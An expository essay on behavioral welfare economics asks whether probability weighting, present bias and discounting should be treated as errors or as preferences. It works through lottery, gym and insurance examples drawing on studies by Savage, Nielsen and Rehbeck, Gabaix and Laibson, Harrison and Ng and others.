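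Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Households sometimes pay more than they need to for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. Price ranks the tariffs regardless of anyone's taste. Average payouts also rank gambles objectively, but whether the ticket buyer should follow that ranking is the point in dispute.

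Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea on an imaginary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They give him these powers and rename him SuperReasoner. He now knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health. But no known formula turns these facts into one ranking, so his reasoning may not settle which to choose. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever food is displayed more prominently, and Infante and colleagues find no principle of sound reasoning that following it would break.

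If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking where his reasoning didn't supply one, and it would be strange to call that invention Joe's true preference. Infante and colleagues also object to identifying the inner agent with slow, deliberate thinking, which psychologists call System 2. They argue that System 2 evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and mainly supports it, so we can't assume that it would produce consistent preferences by itself.

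These arguments show that a person may lack a settled preference, but people could still often have one. After thinking about it, Joe might be certain that he cares more about his health than about cake.

Infante and colleagues also ask where the mistake in probability weighting is supposed to occur. Someone who weights probabilities chooses as if he had false beliefs about them, but if he has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance, he will say that its chance is 1%. They argue that expected utility roughly describes which gambles people choose, not how people reason about them. A departure from the formula is therefore not evidence that the person tried to calculate expected utility and made a mistake.

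This objection is strong against an adviser who has only a fitted curve, but weaker against the noise account of Khaw and colleagues, because that account identifies a mistake in the person's sense of how large a stated probability is.

### How Savage changed his mind

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility its best-known set of axioms, described violating them himself. He had considered Allais's two problems, with prizes half as large as those given earlier, and made the usual choices. In the first problem, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000.

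Savage then set out both problems as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that only the first eleven mattered. Each problem reduced to whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he switched to the safer option in the second problem and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Infante and colleagues find nothing wrong with Savage changing one of his answers, but they deny that this uncovered a preference he had held all along. The axioms required him to change an answer but did not determine which one. He decided by consulting his feelings about a third choice, which he trusted more than his feelings about the other two.

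Debiasing can even change the other one. Suppose someone has the ticket buyer's weighting function, with g = 0.61, and finds $2.5 million 1.3 times as good as $500,000. She makes the same two choices that Savage made at first. If the certain $500,000 has a utility of 1, then without the weighting:

- The riskier option in the first problem is worth 0.10 × 1.3 + 0.89 = 1.02, compared with 1 for the safer one.
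- The riskier option in the second problem is worth 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.13, compared with 0.11 for the safer one.

A debiasing adviser would tell her to take the risk in both problems, but Savage ended up choosing the safer option in both. She could accept expected utility on reflection, revise her choices to fit it as Savage did, and still reject what the adviser calls her true preference.

### Advice without a hidden preference

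Infante and colleagues suggest that analysts could keep the arithmetic of debiasing without claiming that it reveals true preferences. They call this regularisation. An economist modelling unemployment, for example, may have to record one home for every job seeker, although some have two and some have none. The economist picks one without claiming that the person really lives there. A doctor who needs a consistent model to make a decision could likewise fit an expected-utility model to a patient's inconsistent answers.

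Sugden later explained that this requires the analyst to choose a theory to describe the person's behaviour, a standard of rationality, and a rule for converting the description into one that meets the standard. All three choices are the analyst's own. For the ticket, debiasing gave a price of $5 and the closest-fitting power function gave about $2. On Sugden's account, neither number is the buyer's true price. An adviser may recommend that she decline the ticket at $8, but he should say that he is applying a standard he has chosen, not that he is correcting her errors.

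Sugden thinks officials need such a standard more than private citizens do. A citizen can make each decision separately and not care whether her choices are consistent, but an official acts for other people and owes them consistent reasons. Regularisation makes the ticket buyer's adviser more honest, but it gives her no reason to accept his standard.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to judge welfare from choices alone. As Infante and colleagues describe their approach, a planner should respect a person's choice between two options if it stays the same when irrelevant circumstances change. If the choice changes, the planner should accept that he can't rank the options. For example, someone might value a mug at $3.12 when choosing between it and money, but at $7.12 when selling it. By this standard, she is better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $10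 than with the mug, but the planner can't rank the mug against $5.

To reduce the number of such gaps, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices that a person makes when something impairs her attention, her understanding of the information or her ability to act on her decision. Bernheim later proposed a stricter test, which counts a choice as a mistake only if the person acted on a description of the options that conflicts with information she had, and prefers a different option when she understands them correctly.

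This test handles some cases well. If the ticket buyer misread 5% as 50% and would otherwise have declined, the planner can ignore her purchase. If she knows that her chance is 5% and buys the ticket however the seller describes it, the planner should respect the purchase, including any probability weighting it reflects. The planner should also respect both of Savage's original choices if they stay the same under every wording, because the two problems offer different pairs of options and the approach doesn't require answers to different problems to satisfy expected utility. But it is hard to show which description someone acted on, and Sugden doubts that a weighting function's good fit to people's choices shows that they misunderstood anything.

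One could also treat a preference as a way of making sense of what a person does and says in many situations, rather than as something inside the person. Saying that the woman likes long shots would then be like calling a man generous because of how he behaves. An adviser would look for the description that fits the whole pattern. Harrison and Ross (2017), in *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory*, give a reason to look at each person separately. They conclude from earlier studies and new experiments that expected utility describes some people's choices, and that rank-dependent utility describes more of the remaining choices than cumulative prospect theory does. They also attribute most apparent loss aversion to probability weighting, so a high λ in a fitted model may partly reflect probability weighting.

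Ascribing preferences in this way does not require an inner rational agent, but several descriptions can still fit the same pattern, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The woman's reaction to seeing that her choices conflict would add to the pattern, and researchers have studied such reactions directly.

### What people do when their choices conflict

In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against their own answers to problems like Allais's. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports that few changed their choices. The study had only 29 participants and used hypothetical choices, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse confirmed its findings in 2024 using current experimental standards.

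Nielsen and Rehbeck worried that people might revise their choices out of embarrassment when an experimenter explains a rule to them. They therefore let participants choose the rules. Their laboratory experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. Participants saw general rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether it should make a choice for them or whether they would rather choose themselves.
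2. They chose between lotteries that had produced violations of these rules in earlier studies.
3. When their choices broke a rule they had selected, they saw the conflict on one screen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Decisions from every stage could determine what participants earned. The rules included six axioms and, as controls, the opposite of each. Participants selected the axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%, so they were not just accepting whatever the experimenters offered. But those who selected an axiom broke it about as often as those who didn't.

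Across all six axioms, participants resolved 47% of the conflicts by changing their lottery choices to fit the axiom, and only 13% by dropping the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes. But probability weighting mainly conflicts with one of the six, independence, which here means that a preference between two lotteries should survive mixing both with a third in the same proportions. The results for independence were less clear, both in the laboratory and in a follow-up with 500 people online:

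| Rule that participants had selected and broken | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, participants made changes that left a conflict or both dropped the rule and changed their choices.)

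Online participants were as willing to change their choices to fit a deliberately unattractive rule as to fit independence. Some of them probably misunderstood the rules, since those with lower comprehension scores selected the unattractive rule more often. Still, people could have revised their choices because they are generally willing to go along with a rule they have already accepted, so the revisions are weak evidence that they regard breaking independence as a mistake.

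Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found good evidence for only two axioms that people revise towards the axiom more than towards its opposite. The first is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. The second requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C still pick A when C is removed. They confirmed the result for the second axiom with 451 new participants, though the effects were smaller.

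The ticket buyer's weighting satisfies both of these axioms, because rank-dependent utility gives each gamble a fixed value and she picks the gamble with the highest value. The best evidence of acknowledged mistakes therefore concerns mistakes that her weighting doesn't produce. That evidence may be more relevant to the mixture of theories that Peterson and colleagues fitted, in which the weighting of one gamble depends on the other and choices could violate transitivity.

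Herweg and colleagues changed the design because they suspected it favoured the axioms. They left out the axioms' unattractive opposites, which might have made the axioms look better by comparison. They displayed lotteries so that people could compare what each option would pay in the same event, and they used problems in which someone might break an axiom to avoid regret. Participants could revisit all their choices, including those that did not conflict with an axiom they had selected. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed her choices and ended up endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if she kept her choices and ended up rejecting it.

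By this measure, about 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional. Herweg and colleagues could classify almost half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke an axiom, 24% did so only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one intentionally. The experiment tested only the part of independence that Savage relied on, which concerns outcomes that two options share. Intentional violations of this part outnumbered mistakes. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, by contrast, people changed their choices in 55% of such conflicts between choice and axiom, though there were only 22 conflicts.

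Neither experiment shows how common real mistakes are in everyday gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose problems that would produce many violations, and Herweg and colleagues chose problems that gave people a reason to commit them.

### Reconsidering without being told a rule

Other researchers let people reconsider their choices without showing them an axiom. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball surveyed people about investing for retirement, using differently worded questions that should lead to the same choice under expected utility. For example, a 16% chance of $30 could also be described as a 20% chance of reaching a second draw, which then gives an 80% chance of $30. They then pointed out any inconsistencies and let people revise their answers. Herweg and colleagues report that people who saw a simple and a two-stage version side by side revised their choices, on average, in the direction that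 independence requires.

Breig and Feldman intervened even less. They had people divide a budget between risky options, then showed them their decisions and let them make changes, without mentioning an axiom or an inconsistency. Herweg and colleagues report that, overall, studies that let people reconsider in this way find that choices become more consistent with expected utility.

This is useful evidence for interpreting violations as errors, because nobody had told the participants which rule to follow. Some violations apparently come from haste or inattention. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that if people don't learn why two choices conflict, a researcher can't be sure that the later choice is better informed than the earlier one. People might also become more consistent simply by settling into a routine.

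Leaving a conflict unresolved is also ambiguous evidence of a settled preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given axiom and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where participants had to pay $1 to make their own choice instead of following a rule, and so faced more conflicts, the share rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. Many of these participants had probably grown tired of revising, so the conflicts they left unresolved are poor evidence of a considered attitude to risk.

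In the online experiment, people who scored above average on a test of whether they check their first intuition revised towards independence less often than those who scored below average. When their choices conflicted with the axiom, the above-average group brought the choices into line with it in 27% of responses and dropped the axiom in 30%, compared with 36% and 17% for the below-average group. One might expect the opposite if careful thought revealed a preference for independence, though Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that this is only a correlation. One of their participants remarked that the choices that broke a rule were the ones she had found hardest, and that she had switched them all to follow the rule. A rule can help someone decide when she has no firm preference, and her revised choice may then reflect a preference she has just formed.

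The order in which someone reconsiders her choices could affect which preference she settles on. In the common ratio problems, for example, she might choose $23 for certain over an 80% chance of $30, but a 16% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $23. This violates the independence axiom, which requires her to choose the same amount in both problems. If she thinks first about how much she likes certainty, she may choose the $23 in both. If she starts with the second problem, where the chances seem much alike, she may choose the $30 in both. Either result satisfies independence, so an adviser who tried only one order would see her correct an inconsistency and could easily mistake the result for what she had wanted all along.

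## The same dispute over discount rates

A person's choices over time can also conflict. Suppose the woman's ticket wins, and the organiser offers her $100 today or $120 in a month. She has a present-bias factor β of 0.7 and doesn't discount the future in any other way. The $120 is worth 0.7 × 120, or $84, to her today, so she takes the $100. If the organiser had offered $100 in one month or $120 in two, she would have multiplied both sums by 0.7, giving $70 and $84, and chosen the $120. (The example assumes that she spends money when it arrives. With enough savings, she could wait for the $120 and still spend $100 today.)

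A model with β = 0.7 predicts both choices. An adviser should let her take the $100 today if β is part of what she wants, but tell her to wait if it is an error.

### The long-run standard

Many economists would tell her to wait for the $120. Their long-run standard sets β to 1 and keeps any other discounting, so it treats β as an error to correct, much as debiasing treats the weighting function. They argue that she would choose the $120 if asked at any time before the $100 is due, and that she prefers the $100 only on the day she can have it.

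Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, apply this standard to 1,248 members of an American gym. They estimate an average β of 0.55 and a long-run benefit of $9.66 per visit. When a member decides whether to go, that benefit counts as only about $5.31. If the effort feels like a cost of $7, she stays home, although a week earlier she would have planned to go. Carrera and colleagues count the neglected part of the benefit, which they put at $4.39 per visit, as harm that people do to themselves.

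One objection is that the standard favors a person's judgment when planning over her judgment when acting. When the member planned the visit, she didn't have to make the effort that day. That distance may have made her impartial, or it may have led her to dismiss the effort too easily. Counting the earlier days on which she would have agreed with the plan doesn't answer the objection, because she didn't have to exercise on those days either.

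She may also value immediacy. A hungry person can reasonably pay extra to eat now instead of in an hour, yet not care whether next month's dinner is at seven or eight. On this view, the woman's two choices about the prize are consistent, because only the first pair includes money without a wait. As with loss aversion, β could be partly preference and partly error. If she would still count delayed money at 0.9 of its value after reflection, the $120 is worth $108 to her and she should wait for it. A delayed $110 would be worth only $99, so she should take the $100 instead.

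### What people show by committing themselves

To judge whether she herself considers switching to the $100 a mistake, one could look at whether she tries to prevent it. She could use a commitment device, which removes a future option or penalizes choosing it. If she foresees the switch a month ahead, she should be willing to pay up to $14 at that point to prevent it, the difference between $84 and $70.

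Carrera and colleagues offered gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional offer had no financial advantage, but 64%, 49% and 32% chose it at the three thresholds. When the condition was to come fewer times than the threshold, 27 to 34% still chose the conditional offer. About half of those who accepted a contract to exercise more also accepted one to exercise less. Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the demand to mistakes in valuing the contracts, which makes it weaker evidence that people want to control their later selves.

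A better measure is how much members would pay for a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would pay more, she also values the incentive to go. By this measure, members valued an increase in their future attendance at $1.78 to $3.00 per visit on average, so many probably did want to change their behaviour. However, they answered before they had to exercise, so the answers show only what the planner wants. Critics of the long-run standard already accept that she wants this, and the answers don't show why her wishes should prevail.

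A refusal to commit is no better evidence that someone endorses her impatience. The members' actual β was 0.55, but on average they thought it was 0.84. If the same were true of the woman, she would expect to value the $120 at $100.80 and wait for it, so she would see no need to commit. On the day, she would value it at $66 and take the $100.

Commitment can also harm people by the planner's own standard. Carrera and colleagues estimate that those who accepted the contracts for more visits lost an average of $7.91, $18.69 and $10.51 at the three thresholds. Some missed the target and lost the $80, while others put off their visits and then crowded too many into the final days. In the field experiment reported in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose their own savings plans and penalties. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money.

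### Patient people with blurred forecasts

People may also appear impatient because they can't foresee how good a later reward will be. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model someone who cares equally about every date but forecasts distant rewards less precisely than near ones. She imagines the reward and, as in Khaw and colleagues' account of noisy perception, moves the resulting signal towards the value μ that she expects of such rewards:

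estimate = μ + D(t) × (signal − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where t is the delay and α is the variance of the noise for a delay of one period, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. The formula assumes that the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay. If μ is zero, she behaves on average as if she multiplied each reward by D(t), although she has no impatience at all.

Take α = 0.25 per month and two rewards that are really worth 100 and 120 to her:

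| When the rewards arrive | Average estimate of the 100 | Average estimate of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Now and in one month | 100 | 96 |
| In three months and four months | 57 | 60 |

The decision-maker takes the smaller reward when it is available now, but usually chooses the larger one when both are distant. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a researcher who fitted a discount function to such choices would recover D(t), and could easily mistake it for a time preference. A researcher using a hybrid model could make the same mistake.

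They compare her to a driver who sees a pothole far ahead. Hitting it would mean a loss of 4, and steering around it would mean a loss of 2. Most potholes are small and this one is hard to see, so on average she estimates the loss from hitting it at 1.3 and drives on. She would have steered around it if she had seen it clearly.

On this account, taking the immediate 100 is a mistake, but not a lapse of self-control. The woman wouldn't pay to commit herself in advance, because she expects to be better informed later. An adviser should help her picture what she could do with the money next month. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that familiarity with a task affects discounting. In one study, monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a similar task designed to resemble foraging.

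The argument depends on μ being near zero. If she expects prizes like this to be worth about 100, her average estimate of the delayed 120 is 100 + 0.8 × 20, or 116, and she waits. Gabaix and Laibson defend zero by arguing that good and bad events are both common, but this is less convincing for someone choosing between two cash prizes. They also accept that real impatience and present bias can exist alongside imprecise forecasts.

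### Shrinking a payment instead of delaying it

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, examine whether people simply find delayed payments hard to evaluate. They adapted Oprea's mirrors by replacing the delay with arithmetic. The mirror of "$50 in 12 months" was "$50 shrunk 12 times", with the amount falling by 4% at each step. The mirror paid the result immediately, so its correct value is $50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. Each of 500 online participants valued 18 delayed payments and the mirror of each. The delayed payments were hypothetical, but some participants received real bonuses based on the mirrors.

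Participants undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. With mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 additional steps, or 86% as much. A present-bias model fitted to the mirror answers gave β = 0.85. This implies a value of about $40.80 for $50 shrunk once, although the mirror pays $48 immediately.

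Participants might have misunderstood these mirrors, as many did in Oprea's study of lotteries, but Enke and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rely on them. Another 645 people chose between hypothetical payments at different dates, stated how sure they were of each valuation and repeated some choices. In decisions with no doubt and no inconsistency, impatience fell with longer delays only 10% as strongly as in the others. People who chose between real food-delivery vouchers also discounted more steeply over short delays when they expressed doubt. The pattern became stronger when the researchers wrote sums or dates as algebra and set a 25-second time limit.

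Enke and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat such patterns as errors to reduce, not preferences to accommodate. This is well supported for the curved shape of discounting over money, but it doesn't cover the reversal in the woman's choices. When the researchers moved both payments four to six months into the future, participants became more patient, and their implied annual discount rate fell by about 4 percentage points. In the mirrors, the corresponding change went the other way. The effect of moving both dates also didn't grow with people's doubts or with the algebra. Reversals like hers therefore seem to have a different cause, though they were much smaller than the fitted curves implied. An adviser should ask which kind of data produced a β of 0.7 before deciding what it means.

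He should also be careful how he uses his influence. In related work on discounting, Enke and Graeber find that people who are unsure of their choices are more likely to follow expert advice, so they may adopt the adviser's standard without having one of their own.

### A patient and an impatient person who act alike

The long-run standard keeps any discounting other than β, but choices alone may not reveal how strong that discounting is. Economists describe it with a discount factor δ, which multiplies the next period's payoff and equals 1 for a perfectly patient person. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that the usual data record people's situations, actions and what happened next, but never the rewards. Rawat and Rust explain that such behaviour isn't enough to determine δ, the rewards and the person's beliefs all at once. Analysts therefore often set δ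 before estimating the rest.

Two people deciding whether to exercise show the problem. Exercise takes effort today and brings a benefit next period, while staying at home is worth 0.

| | Patient person | Impatient person |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor δ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Effort today | −7 | −2.5 |
| Benefit next period | 9 | 9 |
| Value of exercising | 9 − 7 = 2 | 0.5 × 9 − 2.5 = 2 |

If their choices are equally noisy, they exercise equally often. Other values of δ would fit as well, with the effort set to 9δ − 2. Now suppose the gym charges a fee that costs each of them 4 today. Exercising is then worth −2 to both, so both usually stay at home, and an adviser cannot tell from their visits which of them he is advising. If he considers impatience an error, he would agree with the patient person but tell the impatient one to go, because without discounting her visit is worth 9 − 2.5 − 4 =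 2.5.

Rawat and Rust also describe a reward that fits any behaviour. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. In their model, only this immediate reward then affects the choice, so the person would behave the same way with any δ.

More assumptions or better data can help identify δ. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that δ can be recovered if people's beliefs are correct and their rewards satisfy certain restrictions. In the example without the fee, a gym could add a bonus that arrives next period and is worth 4 to each person at that time. Exercising would then be worth 6 to the patient person and 4 to the impatient one, so the patient person would go more often. To learn from this how much the impatient person discounts, the analyst has to know that both value the bonus equally when they receive it. He still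 wouldn't know whether she should discount that much.

### Doubting the future or caring less about it

The woman may have no present bias and take the $100 because she doubts that the $120 will arrive. If she thinks any delayed payment has a 30% chance of never arriving, the $120 in a month is worth $84 to her on average. If the organiser delays both payments, she values them at $70 and $84, the same values that β = 0.7 produced. If her distrust is justified, she is right to take the $100, and an adviser who set β to 1 would wrongly tell her to wait for the $120.

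Enke and colleagues reduced this problem by telling participants to assume that the hypothetical payments were certain, and by crediting the real vouchers to people's accounts within hours, even if they weren't valid until months later. People still became somewhat more patient when both dates moved back, so distrust probably doesn't explain all of the effect. But the present may appeal to people partly because it is certain. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide real tasks between two weeks, either two days in advance or just before starting, and found far greater present bias when the consequences were certain.

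Caring less about one's own future wellbeing is different, because a person can do so even when she is certain it will come. The economist Arthur Pigou, whom Gabaix and Laibson quote, thought that people see future pleasures as smaller than they are because "our telescopic faculty is defective". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that timing alone gives a person no reason to care less about a part of her life. If he is right, the long-run standard corrects too little, since it leaves ordinary impatience in place. Derek Parfit thought that a person could reasonably care less about a distant future self who will share few of her memories, aims and traits. This might justify some discounting over decades, but it is a poor defence of a 30% drop between today and next month, when the woman will have hardly changed.

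## Which assumptions settle the reading, and how to act without them

An adviser can call a weighting function or a present-bias factor an error only by adding a premise about what the person wants or how she should choose. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several such premises. With each one below, an adviser can either derive advice about the $8 ticket from the ticket buyer's fitted curve or identify what would make that possible.

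| Assumption | Advice at $8 | Weakest point | Data needed beyond her choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes matter, and she should be neutral towards risks to what she values | Decline, because the ticket is worth $5 | The Cookie Monster's caution seems reasonable, and she may enjoy the gamble itself | Her direct judgments of how much better one sum is than another, and whether she cares about anything else |
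| Advice should change her choices only as far as consistency requires | Decline if the model has to fit many gambles, buy if it has to fit only this one | Nobody has a rule for deciding which gambles count | The decisions she will face, and how much each one matters |
| Only choices made in misunderstanding are mistakes | Buy, if she knows the odds and buys however the seller describes them | It is hard to show which description she acted on | Tests of what she understood |
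| Her preference is what she endorses on reflection | Unknown until she reflects | Reflection may create a preference, and its order may decide which one | Her reaction to seeing her choices conflict, in more than one order |
| The better choice is the one that feels better to live through | Buy if she enjoys the wait at least as much as an extra $3 | People want things besides good feelings | Reports of her feelings before and after several draws |
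| Her goal is obvious in some tasks, and she reasons in the same way elsewhere | Decline, if she also overpays for long shots in a game for tokens | She may play for the thrill, or think differently about real money | Evidence of what she wants in the game |

The assumption about misunderstanding is the least disputed. Hardly anyone would defend a purchase by someone who misread 5% as 50%, so an adviser can correct such misunderstandings before committing to anything else. People disagree about cases where a buyer understands the odds and still wants the ticket.

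The data in the last column can show what follows from an assumption, but not which assumption is right. Suppose she dreads every draw, thinks it over carefully and still wants to buy. An adviser who defers to experience would tell her to stop, while one who defers to reflection would let her continue. A majority vote among the six wouldn't help, because the result would depend on which assumptions he had listed.

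### Welfare figures from insurance choices

The choice of assumption also affects estimates of how much people gain or lose from their decisions. Many researchers evaluate insurance for poor households in developing countries by counting how many people buy it. Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, object that take-up doesn't show whether the buyers benefit. They point out that if every purchase counted as a benefit, nobody could find that a decision about insurance had made someone worse off.

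They therefore gave 111 people two tasks. *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences* (Gao, Harrison and Tchernis, 2020) describes the design and reanalyses the data. Each person made 80 choices between pairs of lotteries with stated chances, and 24 choices about whether to insure a sum of money against a possible loss. The policy covered the whole loss. The premium varied between choices and there were two sizes of loss, but the chance of losing stayed the same.

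Harrison and Ng fitted a model of risk preferences to each person's lottery choices. They used expected utility for some people and rank-dependent utility for those whose choices showed clear signs of probability weighting. They then used the model to calculate the guaranteed amount of money that each person would value as much as being insured, and the amount they would value as much as being uninsured. The first amount minus the second is the expected consumer surplus from buying the policy.

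Keeping the weighting matters a great deal in the ticket buyer's case. Suppose she has $100 and a 5% chance of losing it all, which is the same as a 95% chance of having $100.

| How the analyst values her position | Value without insurance | Gain from insuring for $8 | Gain from insuring for $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With her own weighting | $79 | +$13 | −$4 |
| Debiased | $95 | −$3 | −$20 |
| With the closest-fitting power function | $94 | −$2 | −$19 |

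If she insures for $8, an analyst who keeps her weighting reports a $13 gain, and one who debiases it reports a $3 loss. But paying $25 is a mistake in every row. An analyst can therefore keep her weighting and still find errors, as long as he is willing to say that a person sometimes departs from her own pattern.

Harrison and Ng report evidence that people lost expected surplus by making the wrong decision about insurance, and conclude that take-up is a qualitatively incorrect guide to the welfare effects. They count a decision as wrong if it conflicts with the preferences they estimated from lottery choices, so when the two tasks disagree, they blame the insurance choice. A critic could blame the lottery choices instead, or say that people feel differently about protecting money than about gambling for it.

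This criticism is stronger if the models predict badly. *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019) reports an experiment that measured several risk attitudes in 1,730 people and used them to set the parameters of seventeen common models. All of the models predicted insurance choices poorly, often less accurately than random predictions. A model for judging choices needn't predict them, since it won't predict any choice it counts as a mistake. But an analyst who defends a model this way can't also cite its accuracy on insurance as a reason to accept its verdicts.

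Later work extends the method to index insurance, which pays out when a public measure such as rainfall crosses a threshold, whether or not the customer has suffered a loss. Harrison, Ng and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance*, again find that take-up is an unreliable guide to welfare. *Investigating Microinsurance Issues by Using Laboratory Experiments*, a related dissertation, finds that the mismatch between payouts and losses lowers the benefit of such policies. The chance that the insurer won't pay also lowers it considerably. The benefit is greater for people who consistently treat a two-stage risk as equivalent to the single risk it amounts to.

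The figures depend on how the analyst estimates the parameters as well as on the standard he adopts. With the usual statistical method, Gao and colleagues could fit the most general rank-dependent model to only 80 of the 111 people. They then used a Bayesian method, which pulls each person's estimates towards those of the group, and obtained estimates for everyone. For nine of the 80 people with both kinds of estimate, the two methods gave utility curves that bend in opposite directions. The Bayesian estimates nearly eliminated losses of more than $5 on a single decision, though small losses became more common.

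A change in the estimated curve matters even more to an adviser who debiases. In one of Gao and colleagues' cases, the usual method attributed a sharply upward-bending utility curve and extreme pessimism about probabilities to someone for whom the Bayesian method found only mild versions of ordinary caution. Both descriptions implied the same overall dislike of risk. To put numbers on such a case, take a man who prices an even chance of $100 at $40:

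- With u(x) = x², his price implies w(0.5) = 0.16. Without the weighting, the gamble is worth $71 to him.
- With u(x) = x^0.9, his price implies w(0.5) = 0.44. Without the weighting, the gamble is worth $46 to him.

If someone offers him $60 instead of the gamble, the debiasing adviser should tell him to refuse the $60 in the first case and accept it in the second. More choices could show which curve is right. Gao and colleagues found that the group's data can replace some of those extra choices. When they used only 40 of each person's 80 lottery choices, their measure of how well people chose insurance correlated at 0.90 with the measure from all 80. With 20 choices, the correlation was 0.79. But a person with unusual tastes and few recorded choices will look more like everyone else than she is.

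Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Models of Risk Preferences*, discuss Brian Monroe's simulations of another step, in which the analyst first classifies each person as following expected utility or rank-dependent utility. This classification affected the size of the estimated gains and losses more than whether someone gained or lost. They recommend using rank-dependent utility for everyone, because it includes expected utility as a special case. They make an exception for an analyst with an explicit and well-motivated reason to judge choices by expected utility. Defenders of debiasing believe they have such a reason, so the recommendation doesn't settle the dispute with them.

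### Betting on one reading of the ticket

An adviser who can't decide between the assumptions may still have to act. Let q be the probability he gives to the woman's weighting being an error, and 1 − q the probability that it is her preference. If it is her preference, the $8 ticket is worth $13.16 to her and she gains $5.16. If it is an error, she loses $3 on average. The expected gain from buying is

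(1 − q) × 5.16 − q × 3

which is positive when q is below about 0.63. He should therefore let her buy even if he thinks that error is somewhat more likely than preference. The threshold is sensitive to the price. It is 0.88 for a $6 ticket and 0.39 for a $10 one.

More records of her purchases won't help him set q, because both readings predict the same purchases. Other evidence can help if he is willing to say how likely it is under each reading. Suppose he starts with q = 0.5 and asks what she would pay for 5% of $100 in cash. He thinks she would overpay with probability 0.6 if her weighting is an error and 0.2 if it is a preference. If she overpays, q rises to 0.75 and he should advise against the ticket. If she says $5, q falls to 0.33 and he should let her buy. Asking raises the expected gain from $1.08 to about $1.46, so the question is worth about 38 cents of her time, and more if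 she is offered tickets every week.

The calculation treats a dollar of satisfied taste as equal to a dollar of avoided error. Her choices can't confirm this, because doubling every value in one of the readings, along with its noise parameter, leaves all its predictions unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann call such rescaling unproblematic because it doesn't alter how a person ranks her options. But it matters to an adviser who averages over two readings. If he thinks frustrating a taste for long shots is only half as bad as losing the same amount to error, the $5.16 counts as $2.58 and the threshold falls from 0.63 to 0.46. At q = 0.5, he would then tell her to decline.

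Dollars are a natural common scale here, since she gives up the same $8 under either reading and values money linearly. But using them is still a normative assumption, and so is taking the average. An adviser who shares Buchak's view of risk, and applies w(p) = p² to his own uncertainty, would let her buy only if q were below 0.39. His decision therefore raises the same dispute about attitudes to risk as hers.

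### Policies that need less certainty

The adviser can reduce his dependence on q by choosing a policy that does little harm if he has misread her. In 2003, the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues proposed this as a test for regulation and called it asymmetric paternalism. A rule passes if it greatly benefits people who make errors and does little or no harm to people who don't. Default options and cooling-off periods for big purchases are typical candidates.

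Three policies for the $8 ticket illustrate the test:

- The adviser stops every purchase.
- He makes "no ticket" the default, which a buyer can change with one click. Suppose that 80% of people whose weighting is an error keep the default, and that 20% of people who really like long shots keep it too, because they don't get round to clicking.
- He tells each buyer the ticket's average payout. Suppose that this takes 10 cents' worth of her time and persuades half of those making an error, but nobody else.

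The percentages are invented, but they show how the policies differ. The table compares each one with letting people buy as they please.

| Policy | Average effect if the weighting is an error | Average effect if it is a preference | Helps on average when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the purchase | +$3.00 | −$5.16 | 0.63 |
| Default of no ticket | +$2.40 | −$1.03 | 0.30 |
| Show the average payout | +$1.40 | −$0.10 | 0.07 |

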